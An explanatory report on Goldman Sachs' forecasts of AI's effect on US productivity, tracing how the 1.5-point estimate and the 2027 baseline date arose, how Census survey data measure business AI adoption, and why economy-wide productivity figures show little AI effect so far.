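# When Goldman Sachs economists expect AI to raise productivity: the 2027 forecast and its revisions

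## What did Goldman forecast in 2023, and where does the date 2027 come from?

Goldman Sachs is a US investment bank whose research division publishes economic growth forecasts for its clients. Jan Hatzius, the bank's chief economist, heads that division. Two economists on his team, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, wrote the 2023 reports on generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request). Many of the numbers the press credits to "Goldman" or to Hatzius are Briggs and Kodnani's.

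In March 2023, Briggs and Kodnani estimated that generative AI could raise US labor productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years if businesses adopted it widely. They gave no starting date. In October 2023, they added AI to Goldman's baseline growth forecast, the figures the bank actually uses, with a US boost of 0.1 percentage points in 2027 that rises to 0.4 points by 2034.

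Labor productivity is output per hour worked. As Hatzius explains in Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *The Five-Minute Brief* (2026), it is real GDP (the value of everything an economy produces, adjusted for inflation) divided by the number of hours people worked. Over the past century or more, US labor productivity has typically risen about 2% a year. A percentage point measures the difference between two percentages. If growth goes from 1.5% to 3% a year, it has risen by 1.5 percentage points, although it has also doubled.

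Potential GDP growth is the pace an economy can keep up over the long run. In Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025), Manuel Abecasis, another Goldman economist, splits it into growth in labor productivity and growth in the workforce. If people keep working the same number of hours, an extra point of productivity growth adds roughly a point to GDP growth, so the March productivity figure can fairly be compared with the October GDP figure.

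### The March 2023 estimate, step by step

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* on 26 March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT came out. Four names appear on the cover, but Briggs and Kodnani signed the text.

Briggs and Kodnani started by estimating which work tasks AI could do. They used O*NET, a US database that describes the work content of more than 900 occupations and rates the difficulty of each activity from 1 to 7. They judged that AI could take on 13 of the 39 activities, such as processing information or scheduling work, up to a difficulty of 4. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building is rated 4, while analyzing the cost of medical care at every US hospital is rated 6, so they assumed AI could not do the latter. They also excluded occupations whose workers spend much of their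 time outdoors or doing physical labor.

They then weighted the tasks by importance and complexity, and the occupations by how many people work in them. They estimated that AI could automate about a quarter of work tasks in the US, a similar share in the euro area and 18% worldwide. In the US, the share was 46% in office and administrative support and 44% in legal work, but only 6% in construction. The exposed tasks were spread across many jobs rather than making up a quarter of them entirely. Two-thirds of US occupations had some exposure to AI, and in most of those it could take over between a quarter and a half of the workload.

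To estimate how AI would affect workers, Briggs and Kodnani assumed that it would replace those in jobs where it could do at least half the tasks, assist those in jobs where it could do 10% to 49%, and not affect the rest. On that assumption, AI would displace 7% of US workers, assist 63% and not affect 30%. They acknowledged that the 50% threshold was illustrative. The actual split would depend on how employers responded.

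The productivity gain has three parts. Employers save the labor of the displaced 7% of workers. The workers who keep their jobs put at least some of their freed time into other useful work. Most of the displaced workers find new jobs, though in slightly less productive positions, which changes average productivity. To estimate the second part, Briggs and Kodnani used five academic studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, in which worker productivity generally grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster after adoption. This is probably the least certain part of the estimate. Early adopters may be the firms with the most to gain, and Briggs and Kodnani themselves warned that results from these older systems were hard to extrapolate to generative AI.

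Finally, they spread the whole gain over ten years, which came to around 1.5 percentage points a year. Added to a recent average of 1.5%, that would double productivity growth. Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth* (2023) compared the estimate with a slightly lower average, 1.3% a year in the decade through 2022, which makes the increase look larger.

The range around that central estimate ran from 0.3 to 3.0 points, depending mostly on how capable AI became. If AI never got past tasks of difficulty 2, the boost fell to 0.3 points, and if it reached difficulty 6, the boost rose to 2.9. With no displacement of workers, the boost was still 1.2 points, and with much more displacement it was 2.4. Spreading the same gains over 20 years cut the annual boost roughly in half, and spreading them over 30 years cut it to a third.

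Briggs and Kodnani called the timing of a boom "hard to predict" and named no year. Their ten-year period begins only once about half of businesses have adopted generative AI, whenever that happens. They left the estimate out of the baseline forecasts because they thought AI's capability and its adoption timeline were both too uncertain. The claim that Goldman expects 1.5 points a year from 2027 combines two separate reports.

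### The October 2023 step down to 0.4 points

Seven months later, Goldman's economists put numbers in the forecast. According to Christopher Anstey, who covered the October note for Bloomberg, they expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points to US GDP growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2034, bringing growth to 2% and 2.3% in those years. Without AI, the forecast would be 1.9% for both years, so AI accounts for all of the acceleration between them.

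Other economies start later or gain less. The euro area gets its first 0.1 points in 2028 and reaches 0.3 by 2034. Japan reaches 0.3 points by 2033, and China 0.2 by 2034. Goldman's *Macro Outlook 2024*, by Hatzius, Wilson, Briggs and others, confirmed the upgrade to longer-run growth of 0.4 points for the US, 0.3 for other developed markets and 0.2 for the more advanced emerging markets.

Briggs and Kodnani kept the 1.5-point estimate, and Goldman Sachs repeated it in its public summary of the October report. The estimate of the eventual gain in global GDP rose from 7% over ten years in March to as much as 15% in the long run by October. The October figure assumed that automation would not put workers out of work permanently and that investment would keep pace. Briggs and Kodnani gave two reasons why their forecast stayed small despite the larger potential gain.

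One is double counting. A forecast of US growth already includes much technological progress, because it extends a trend that computers, software and the internet helped to create. Spending on information and communication technology had been the main driver of productivity growth in major economies for 20 to 30 years. If AI continues this pattern, part of its contribution is already in the trend, and adding the full 1.5 points would count that part twice. Alvin Cabral's article for The National, *Generative AI's economic contribution likely to rise, Goldman Sachs says*, quoted Briggs and Kodnani as saying that some AI gains "may substitute for growth that would otherwise occur".

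The other reason is that the trend itself may be weakening. Briggs and Kodnani pointed to research on total factor productivity, which is output divided by labor and capital combined, and which economists often treat as a measure of technological progress. The research suggested that it grows by a fixed amount each year, rather than by a fixed percentage as economists usually assume. Its growth rate would then fall over time. Something that starts at 100 and gains 1 each year grows by 1% at first, but by only 0.67% once it has reached 150. If so, AI has to offset a slow decline in the growth rate before it can raise growth at all.

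The economist Thomas Philippon made this argument in the 2022 working paper *Additive Growth*, which is very likely the research Goldman's economists had in mind. He found that the yearly step changed size in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, and Anstey reported that Goldman's economists counted just three such breaks since the 1500s. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) strengthened the case for the US, finding that the data favor the straight-line model even when the analysis starts from assumptions that count against it.

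Briggs and Kodnani said a new break would change the outlook and was possible, but that it was premature to forecast one given the limits of AI models in 2023. This is in some tension with the March report, which used the boom that followed the electric motor as a precedent for the size of AI's effect. By October, according to Anstey, Goldman's team was placing AI's effect well below that of electrification. Using the precedent for AI's potential but not for the baseline forecast leaves a lot to judgment.

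Slow adoption must also explain some of the gap, though Goldman did not list it as one of the two reasons. In the March report's scenarios, spreading the gains over 30 years lowered the annual boost to 0.5 points, still above the 0.4 that the baseline reaches in 2034. Goldman's public summary does not split the 1.1-point gap between double counting, a weaker trend and slow adoption, so outsiders cannot tell which matters most.

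### What the two figures add up to

If an hour of work produces $100 of output today and productivity grows 1.5% a year, an hour will produce about $116 in ten years. If the March boost raises growth to 3% a year, it will produce about $134, or roughly 16% more. That is close to Goldman's own estimate, which a 2024 Investing.com article, *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption*, gave as a 15% cumulative increase in US labor productivity and GDP.

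The baseline can also be added up, but only as an illustration, because it means assuming values for the years between the published endpoints. If the boost rises in a straight line from 0.1 percentage points in 2027 to 0.4 in 2034, it averages 0.25 points over eight years, which leaves the economy about 2% larger in 2034 than it would have been without AI.

One figure implies a gain about eight times the size of the other. The two are consistent because the larger covers ten years of widespread use, while the smaller covers the first eight years of a slow start. The smaller one is the forecast, so a reader checking it against 2027 data would be looking for a tenth of a percentage point, which is far smaller than the usual variation in GDP from one year to the next.

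### Why 2027

Hatzius and colleagues based their case for a delay on two older technologies, the electric motor, which they dated to about 1890, and the personal computer, which they dated to 1981. They found that in both cases a productivity boom began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of US businesses had adopted the technology, and that annual productivity growth was then about 1.5 percentage points higher for a decade.

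Electricity shows why the wait can be so long. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, traced a marked acceleration in US manufacturing productivity after World War I to a new way of running factories, built around the electric dynamo. Manufacturers needed more than the motor; they had to work out and adopt a different kind of factory. The dating also shows that the rule is loose, since the end of the war came closer to 30 years after 1890 than 20.

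By October, the lag had become "more than a decade" and the threshold had become half of *affected* businesses. The new threshold is an improvement, because the adoption curves behind the rule tracked electricity in manufacturing, which excluded farms, and computers in workplaces. But it is also harder to apply to AI, since someone has to decide which businesses count as affected.

The historical precedents alone would not give a date of 2027. Twenty years after ChatGPT's release is 2042, and even "more than a decade" after it is later than 2032. A 2026 Goldman study of the computer era put the delay at 8 to 12 years, according to Fortune (2026). Two cases are also a weak basis for a rule.

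Briggs and Kodnani moved the date forward because of what executives expected, as they explained in Goldman Sachs' *AI investment forecast to approach $200 billion globally by 2025*, published in August 2023 between the two big reports. Only 4% of US firms had reported using AI in a 2021 survey. Fewer than a quarter of chief executives expected generative AI to affect their company or reduce their need for labor within one to three years, but a significant majority expected to have adopted it within three to ten. Briggs and Kodnani concluded that, if the executives were right, AI would start to have a meaningful effect on the US economy between 2025 and 2030.

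That seems to be where 2027 comes from. It is near the middle of the August window and toward the early end of the executives' three to ten years, which run from 2026 to 2033 if counted from 2023. Briggs (2023) includes the same survey evidence in the slides for *The Economic Potential of Generative AI*, a talk from that November. According to Cabral, the October projections drew on past productivity gains after technological breakthroughs, commentary from business leaders, and the order in which countries have tended to adopt new technology. Neither Cabral nor Goldman's summary gives a formula for deriving a year from those inputs. The date looks like an informed judgment that relies on executives' guesses about what their companies would do several years later.

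According to Cabral, Goldman expected AI to add no more than 0.1 percentage points to US growth before 2027. The same limit held until some point between 2028 and 2032 for other rich countries and the more advanced emerging economies, and until at least 2034 for the rest of the emerging world. So 2027 is roughly when the US effect becomes large enough to show up in a forecast rounded to one decimal place. Briggs and Kodnani expected broad US adoption to begin speeding up only in the second half of the decade, and did not predict a boom in 2027 or that half of businesses would be using AI by then.

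Goldman's economists expected spending on AI equipment to come before any major gain in productivity, so the 2027 date does not apply to that spending either. In the August article, they forecast AI investment of close to $100 billion in the US and $200 billion worldwide by 2025. Building data centers can add to GDP even before anyone becomes more productive by using them.

A year after the first report, an interviewer in Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP* asked Briggs whether the data had changed the forecast. Briggs said it had not, because the forecasts "don't assume any AI boost at all before 2027". At the time, about 5% of companies said they were using generative AI in regular production.

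## How many businesses use AI, and how does Goldman track it?

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, by the measure Goldman's economists follow. The share was under 4% in 2023. Only part of the rise since then is real, because the US Census Bureau introduced a broader survey question in November 2025. Since that change, the share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year. At that pace, half of businesses would be using AI around 2030.

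### The survey behind the figure

Goldman takes its adoption rate from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. According to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and divides it into six panels of roughly 200,000. It surveys one panel at a time, so each business gets the questions once every 12 weeks. The sample covers businesses with employees in most industries but leaves out farms, railroads and a few others.

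In two of the regular questions, the Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks and whether they expect to be using it in the next six months. They can answer yes, no or "do not know", and the Bureau includes the "do not know" answers in the total when it calculates percentages. Every business counts equally, regardless of how many employees it has.

The survey is voluntary, and most businesses don't respond. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reported an average response rate of about 16% in the survey's first months of asking about AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) put the rate at around 10% two years later, which still meant about 117,000 businesses. The Bureau adjusts its estimates for differences in response by state, industry and size. If AI users are more or less willing to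 answer than otherwise similar businesses, the adjustment won't correct for it.

### Two changes of wording

Until autumn 2025, the survey asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". The question was not meant to capture simple tasks such as drafting emails, which the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) contrasts with this kind of use. Since November 17, 2025, the survey has asked about AI used "in any of its business functions", including marketing, accounting and hiring. The change almost doubled reported use, according to the trade publication TechInformed.

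Readings from before and after the change cannot be joined into one series. The Bureau did not run the two questions side by side, and a government shutdown stopped the survey for the six weeks before the new question began, so any real growth in those weeks is mixed up with the effect of the wording. Scaling up the old figures would not work either, because the effect differed so much by industry. In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) found that reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. Presumably many manufacturers were using AI in the office but not on the production line.

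In October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI, the survey changed its wording again and began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the term used to be AI. The software developer Simon Willison described the change in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The first results from the new wording were due in early November, so the latest figures probably use it.

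IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported that 13.9% of businesses were unsure whether they used AI, compared with the 10% to 11% that Allen found a year earlier. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase. But unsure businesses still count in the total, which lowers the adoption rate. Excluding that 13.9% would raise a 25% adoption rate to 29%.

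### Goldman's AI Adoption Tracker

The AI Adoption Tracker is a recurring Goldman report by Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs on AI investment, business use, productivity and jobs. It takes its headline adoption rate from the Census Bureau. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a Fortune article by Lichtenberg (2026), reports that the tracker's December 1, 2026 edition put business use at 25.0%, up 0.4 percentage points from the previous reading. That edition also put US investment in AI hardware, which is separate from adoption, at $697 billion above its 2022 level.

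The table below starts with the 3.8% in the Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023). The two September figures are calculated from Allen's finding that use grew by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a starting point of about 5.7%. Two earlier tracker readings come from Wallstreetcn's *The surge in AI adoption among American companies?* (2025) and Lichtenberg's *AI is saving workers up to an hour a day* (2026). The autumn 2026 reading comes from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

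| Date | Businesses using AI | Expecting to use it within six months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 3.8% | 6.5% | Census Bureau |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | Bonney and colleagues |
| September 2024 | about 5.7% | – | Allen |
| September 2025 | about 9.6% | – | Allen |
| *November 2025* | *Question broadened* | *Do not compare across this row* | |
| December 2025 | 17.4% | – | Wallstreetcn |
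| March 2026 | just under 19% | 22.3% | Lichtenberg |
| May 2026 | 19.8% | – | Census Bureau |
| Early October 2026 | 24.6% | – | Kent Applied |
| December 2026 | 25.0% | 28.2% | Lichtenberg |

The 28.2% in the last row is the share of businesses that expect to use AI within six months. It includes most of the 25.0% that already use AI, because the survey asks current users about the next six months too. Businesses as a group therefore expect a rise of about 3 points. Fortune's article mistakenly says that "another" 28.2% of workplaces expect to use AI within six months, which would bring the total to 53%.

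Fortune also describes the figure as a share of establishments, which usually means individual workplaces. The survey goes to companies, so a chain with many locations counts once in the national total. Because each two-week reading comes from a different panel, a small change, such as a rise of 0.4 points, could be noise. Allen averages four readings at a time to smooth out such changes.

### Which businesses use it

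AI use is highest in industries where people mostly work with information. In early May 2026, the Census Bureau found that 39.7% of businesses in the information sector used AI, as did 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail, compared with 19.8% nationally. According to Allen's figures, about 33% of professional services businesses and 8% of hotels and restaurants used AI at the end of 2025. Within the information sector, AI use among computing and publishing firms was above 60% by the December 2026 tracker.

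Large firms are well ahead of small ones. Willison averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026 and got these rates:

| Employees | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The smallest firms use AI slightly more than firms just above them in size. This may be partly because younger firms tend to be both small and keen on AI. But according to the December tracker, growth in AI use had slowed among firms with fewer than ten employees, while more than half of firms with over 250 employees expected to be using AI within six months, up from 40% a year earlier.

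*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of businesses using AI applied it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The paper draws on extra questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. Such limited use falls well short of reorganizing a business around AI, the way factories eventually reorganized around electric motors.

### How well businesses predict their own use

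Goldman's 2027 date relied partly on what executives expected to do several years later, so the accuracy of such expectations matters. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper by Highfill and Samuels from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compared businesses' six-month predictions of their AI use in the BTOS with their actual use. The average error was within 2 percentage points, according to the bureau's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, though accuracy varied greatly by industry.

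Businesses at first overestimated how quickly their use of AI would grow. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, TechInformed reported. Use then briefly grew faster than expected, before expectations and actual use came close together. In late 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

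An error of 2 points is significant because the changes being predicted are also small. The December tracker found that AI use was 2.3 points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier, which means they had predicted 22.7%. Use was 19.8% in early May, so they had expected a rise of about 3 points, and the actual rise was about 5. They were right that use would grow but missed over 40% of the increase. Even accurate six-month predictions would be little evidence that the three-to-ten-year guesses executives made in 2023 are reliable.

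### Why other surveys find much higher use

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI. Other surveys also come out far above the Census Bureau's figure. Allen set three US surveys from late 2025 side by side:

| Survey | Who answers | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
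| BTOS | Businesses | Share of firms using AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Share of workers using generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Share of workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |

Much of the difference between surveys comes from whether they count firms or workers. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ only about 27% of workers. Those with 250 or more make up under 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers. Large firms use AI more, so counting by workers gives a higher figure. Allen thought differences in samples and in what each survey counts were probably the main reason for the gap.

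The Census data suggest that weighting by employment explains only part of the 60-point gap between the BTOS and the executive survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting the BTOS answers by number of employees raises the adoption rate from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of those points. The executive survey gives 69% even without such weighting. Large firms make up a far greater share of its sample than of the economy, but the questions and the people answering them must matter too.

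The executive survey asks which of seven listed technologies the firm uses, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning. The result falls from 78% to 54% when only large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are counted. The BTOS asks one general question about the last two weeks, and Allen suggests that some respondents may still take it to mean substantial use. When the Bureau asked in the BTOS whether workers used AI in their tasks, 23% of firms said yes, 5 percentage points more than said the business used it.

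The answer may also depend on who fills in the form. When the Census Bureau tested its AI questions in 2023, some respondents worked in finance or accounting and did not know their company's technical plans. Senior executives should know more, but Allen notes that they may feel pressure to say their company uses AI.

More people use AI at all than use it regularly. In the survey of individuals, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. More than two-thirds of the executives that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

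Another estimate comes from the spending records of Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software and tracks the share of its customers that pay for AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts that share at 55.9% for September 2026. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of US businesses, and the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's data miss free tools and AI built into other software.

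The BTOS is the best of these sources for the share of all US businesses that use AI, as Allen concludes. It is less suited to judging how much of the economy AI has reached, because a small shop counts as much as a national employer. The 32% is probably a better guide to that than the 18%.

### When half of businesses might use AI

Goldman's historical rule was that productivity booms began when about half of businesses, or in a later version half of affected businesses, had adopted a technology. The tracker's adoption rate rose 7.6 points in a year, from 17.4% in December 2025 to 25.0% in December 2026. At that pace, the remaining 25 points would take about 3.3 years, and half of businesses would be using AI in spring 2030.

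That calculation uses readings from both before and after the change of name in October 2026. The Census readings from before the change rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, a rate of 8.3 points a year, which gives a date of late 2029.

The rise in AI use sped up, though, from 2.5 points between mid-November and early May to 4.8 points in the next five months. The projected date is mid-2031 at the slower rate and the end of 2028 at the faster one. One year of data is too little to tell which rate is the better guide.

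New technologies also tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining businesses prove harder to persuade. A standard S-shaped curve drawn through the two tracker readings reaches 50% of businesses in spring 2029 if it levels off at 100%, and in mid-2030 if it levels off at 60%. Use could plausibly level off well below 100%, because in the 2023–24 survey, the most common reason businesses gave for not using AI was that it did not apply to them.

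Counting only affected businesses could bring the date forward. If, for illustration, AI is relevant to two-thirds of businesses, including all current users, then half of that group is a third of all businesses. Adoption would reach that level in early 2028 if it grew by 7.6 percentage points a year. Firms with more than 250 employees may get there even sooner. If their own predictions are right, over half of them will be using AI by mid-2027.

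## Why has so little shown up in the productivity data?

Studies of particular tasks find that AI makes workers about a quarter more productive, but economists at Goldman and the Federal Reserve have found little effect so far in the figures for the whole US economy. Much of the difference arises because most workers use AI for a small part of their work or not at all. US productivity has grown faster since 2020 than in the decade before, but the pickup began before many businesses used generative AI.

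### How a 23% gain becomes a fraction of a percent

Dong and Briggs collect task-level results in the AI Adoption Tracker. Lichtenberg reported that in the March 2026 edition, the average productivity gain was 23% in academic studies and around 33% in companies' own accounts. The company figure may be higher because companies tend to publicize their successes.

According to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from The Economist, AI's effect on the whole economy depends on how widely businesses adopt it, how intensively they use it and how much it improves each task. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate. Early in 2026, businesses using AI employed about 32% of workers. If those workers did a tenth of their work with AI and became 23% more productive at it, the overall gain would be 0.32 × 0.10 × 0.23, or about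 0.7%.

A tenth may be too high, since the executives that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week. At that rate, the gain falls to 0.3%. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's release, these estimates come to between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points a year. If half of workers used AI for a quarter of their work, the same 23% would raise productivity by almost 3%.

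Official productivity growth varies by more than that from one quarter to the next. Quartz (2026) reported year-over-year growth of 2.8% in the first quarter of 2026, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported 2.2% in the second.

The multiplication also assumes that a gain on one task carries through to the finished product, which often doesn't happen. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), points out that experiments usually measure speed on tasks such as writing code, while the delays may lie elsewhere. If writing code takes a third of the time on a project and AI makes it 30% faster, the project finishes only about 8% sooner, because testing and approval take as long as before.

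Saved time doesn't always become output either. Dong and Briggs cited OpenAI data in which employees at companies with ChatGPT enterprise accounts saved 40 to 60 minutes a day, around a tenth of a working day. That may overstate the typical saving, because OpenAI sells those accounts and their users are presumably keener on AI than most workers. Measured productivity rises only if the employees produce more in the same paid hours, or if their employer pays for fewer hours to get the same output.

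### What Goldman found in company results

Early in 2026, Ronnie Walker, a senior US economist at Goldman, found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). Walker also reviewed what companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, said about their results for the fourth quarter of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026). Management teams at 70% of them discussed AI, but only 10% quantified its effect in a specific use, and 1% quantified its effect on earnings. Where companies measured a productivity gain, the median was around 30%, mostly in customer support and software development.

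Goldman's economists repeated the exercise in August 2026 with second-quarter results, and the percentages had barely changed. Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* (2026) reported that 11% of S&P 500 companies quantified a productivity gain from a specific use of AI and 2% quantified an effect on earnings. The economists found no statistically significant difference in earnings growth between the companies reporting productivity gains and the rest. Median earnings rose 17% in the first group and 14% in the second, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings* (2026). That article mistakenly describes the 11% as a share of the 2%.

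The comparison has limited statistical power. Eleven percent of the index is about 55 companies, and a three-point gap between groups of that size could easily be chance. But companies that volunteer a number are probably the ones with the best results, which should have made a difference easier to find.

Earnings are also an indirect test of productivity. If a company produces more per hour but its competitors do too, it may have to cut its prices, so customers get the benefit and profits stay the same.

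Most companies were still spending very little on AI. Median spending rose from $5 per employee per month at the start of 2026 to $12 in July, while the top tenth of spenders went from $240 to $650. Spending $12 per employee per month is unlikely to have changed a large company's earnings already.

### Why spending on AI adds so little to GDP

In August 2026, Goldman economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle put US AI investment at about $600 billion for the year, or roughly 2% of GDP, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). Yet Hatzius had said in January that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025.

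The remark almost certainly comes from the Atlantic Council's *AI, supply chains, and trade resets* (2026), an interview that the Washington think tank first broadcast on January 8. Gizmodo's *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year* (2026) quotes Hatzius as saying that much of the spending "adds to Taiwanese GDP, and it adds to Korean GDP", but adds little to US GDP.

Statisticians calculate GDP by adding consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports, because GDP covers only what a country produces itself. If a US company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, so US GDP doesn't change. The subtraction only removes goods that Americans bought but didn't make, so the imports themselves don't reduce GDP. If the company also pays US builders $30 million for the data center, GDP rises by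 $30 million.

Estimates that leave out the subtraction can look very large. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Briggs told the Washington Post that AI-led growth had been "a very intuitive story", which may have kept people from examining it more closely.

Soto and colleagues estimated that AI-related spending added about 0.75 percentage points to annualized GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025, but net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14 (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). For the first quarter of 2026, they estimated a contribution after imports of 0.73 points, about a third of that quarter's growth.

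The second of those figures is far above anything Goldman has published, partly because Soto and colleagues count all software and computers, including ordinary office machines. They do this because the national accounts have no separate line for AI. Imports also vary a lot from quarter to quarter, so a single quarter is a poor guide to the year.

Goldman's own estimates have stayed close to 0.1 points. In September 2025, its analysts calculated that AI had added $45 billion to measured GDP since 2022, or about 0.1 points of growth a year, according to Fortune (2025). They thought the true contribution was $160 billion, or 0.3 points a year, and that the official figures missed most of it. In March 2026, Walker expected AI spending to add 0.1 to 0.2 points that year. Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026), published in September, gives a net contribution of about 0.1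 points, which is nearly the same as January's estimate of "basically zero".

The 0.1 points in the baseline forecast for 2027 are the extra growth Goldman expects from people using AI, whereas the September number is an estimate of AI's present contribution to measured GDP. A data center under construction can add to GDP without raising output per hour, because building it also takes hours of work.

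### Is AI behind the faster growth since 2020?

Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. That matches both the average annual growth since 1947 and the average since the end of 2019, though it is well above the 2010s pace of about 1.5% a year.

Hatzius considers the improvement real. At a June 2026 event covered by The National (2026), he said that he saw "an acceleration in underlying productivity growth" and that AI could provide a significant boost over the coming decade.

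In an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy research organization, University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson examined whether AI caused the acceleration in productivity growth. Leaving aside a spike and reversal during the pandemic, which was probably mostly a measurement problem, he found that productivity had grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, and AI investment was still small relative to the economy. The timing fits better with the rise in new businesses and job changes during the pandemic. Syverson concluded that AI was unlikely to be the sole initial cause, though it could be contributing by now.

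Federal Reserve staff came to a similar view in November. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI's effect on aggregate productivity "appear[s] to be small so far" and that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They finished most of the analysis in June, so it takes little account of the second half of 2026. They also thought AI would probably eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity.

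Other changes may have helped raise productivity. Tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. That raises average output per hour even if the remaining workers produce no more than before.

The best evidence for an AI effect is that productivity growth has risen most in the industries that use AI most. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reported calculations by Eric Basmajian of EPB Research, who combined the three industries with the highest AI use: information, professional services and finance. Their output per worker has grown about 5% a year since the end of 2022, up from a trend of 2.2%. In the rest of the private economy, growth rose only from 0.9% to 1.4%.

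The three industries produce about a quarter of private output, so their extra 2.8 points a year would add roughly 0.7 points to growth across the private economy. If AI had caused all of that, its effect would already be several times the result of the multiplication above.

AI is probably responsible for only part of it, because these industries were ahead before generative AI existed. In the information sector, which includes software publishing, telecommunications and data processing, output per worker grew 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. But growth has averaged 7.7% a year since 2010, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector also has only 1.8% of US jobs.

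Falling employment also explains some of the rise. Between late 2022 and mid-2026, the information sector's output grew 35% while its employment fell 10%, so output per job rose 50%. About a quarter of that increase came from the fall in employment. Some of the job losses may have come from companies reversing their pandemic hiring sprees.

The Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch found that the productivity rise barely shows up in the UK, Canada or continental Europe, although businesses there can buy the same AI tools. Lower adoption could explain some of the gap, but so could differences unrelated to AI.

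Economists who compared all industries got mixed results. Syverson compared each sector's AI use with the change in its contribution to productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25. Sectors that used more AI improved more, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance. Retail weakened the relationship because its productivity accelerated sharply despite low AI use. Without retail, the correlation was more than twice as strong, but Syverson warned against relying on that result because dropping an inconvenient sector can make almost any pattern look better.

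*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), an analysis for the Kansas City Fed, also found faster productivity growth in industries that used more AI, but AI use explained little of the overall pickup. Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by their exposure to AI and found that productivity grew faster in the most exposed group. If AI's effect were growing, that group should have pulled further ahead, but the trends in all three groups had been fairly consistent over time.

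In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, 89% of executives said AI had made no difference to their firm's labor productivity over the previous three years. The survey defined productivity as sales per employee, so executives could have overlooked gains that their firms passed on to customers through lower prices.

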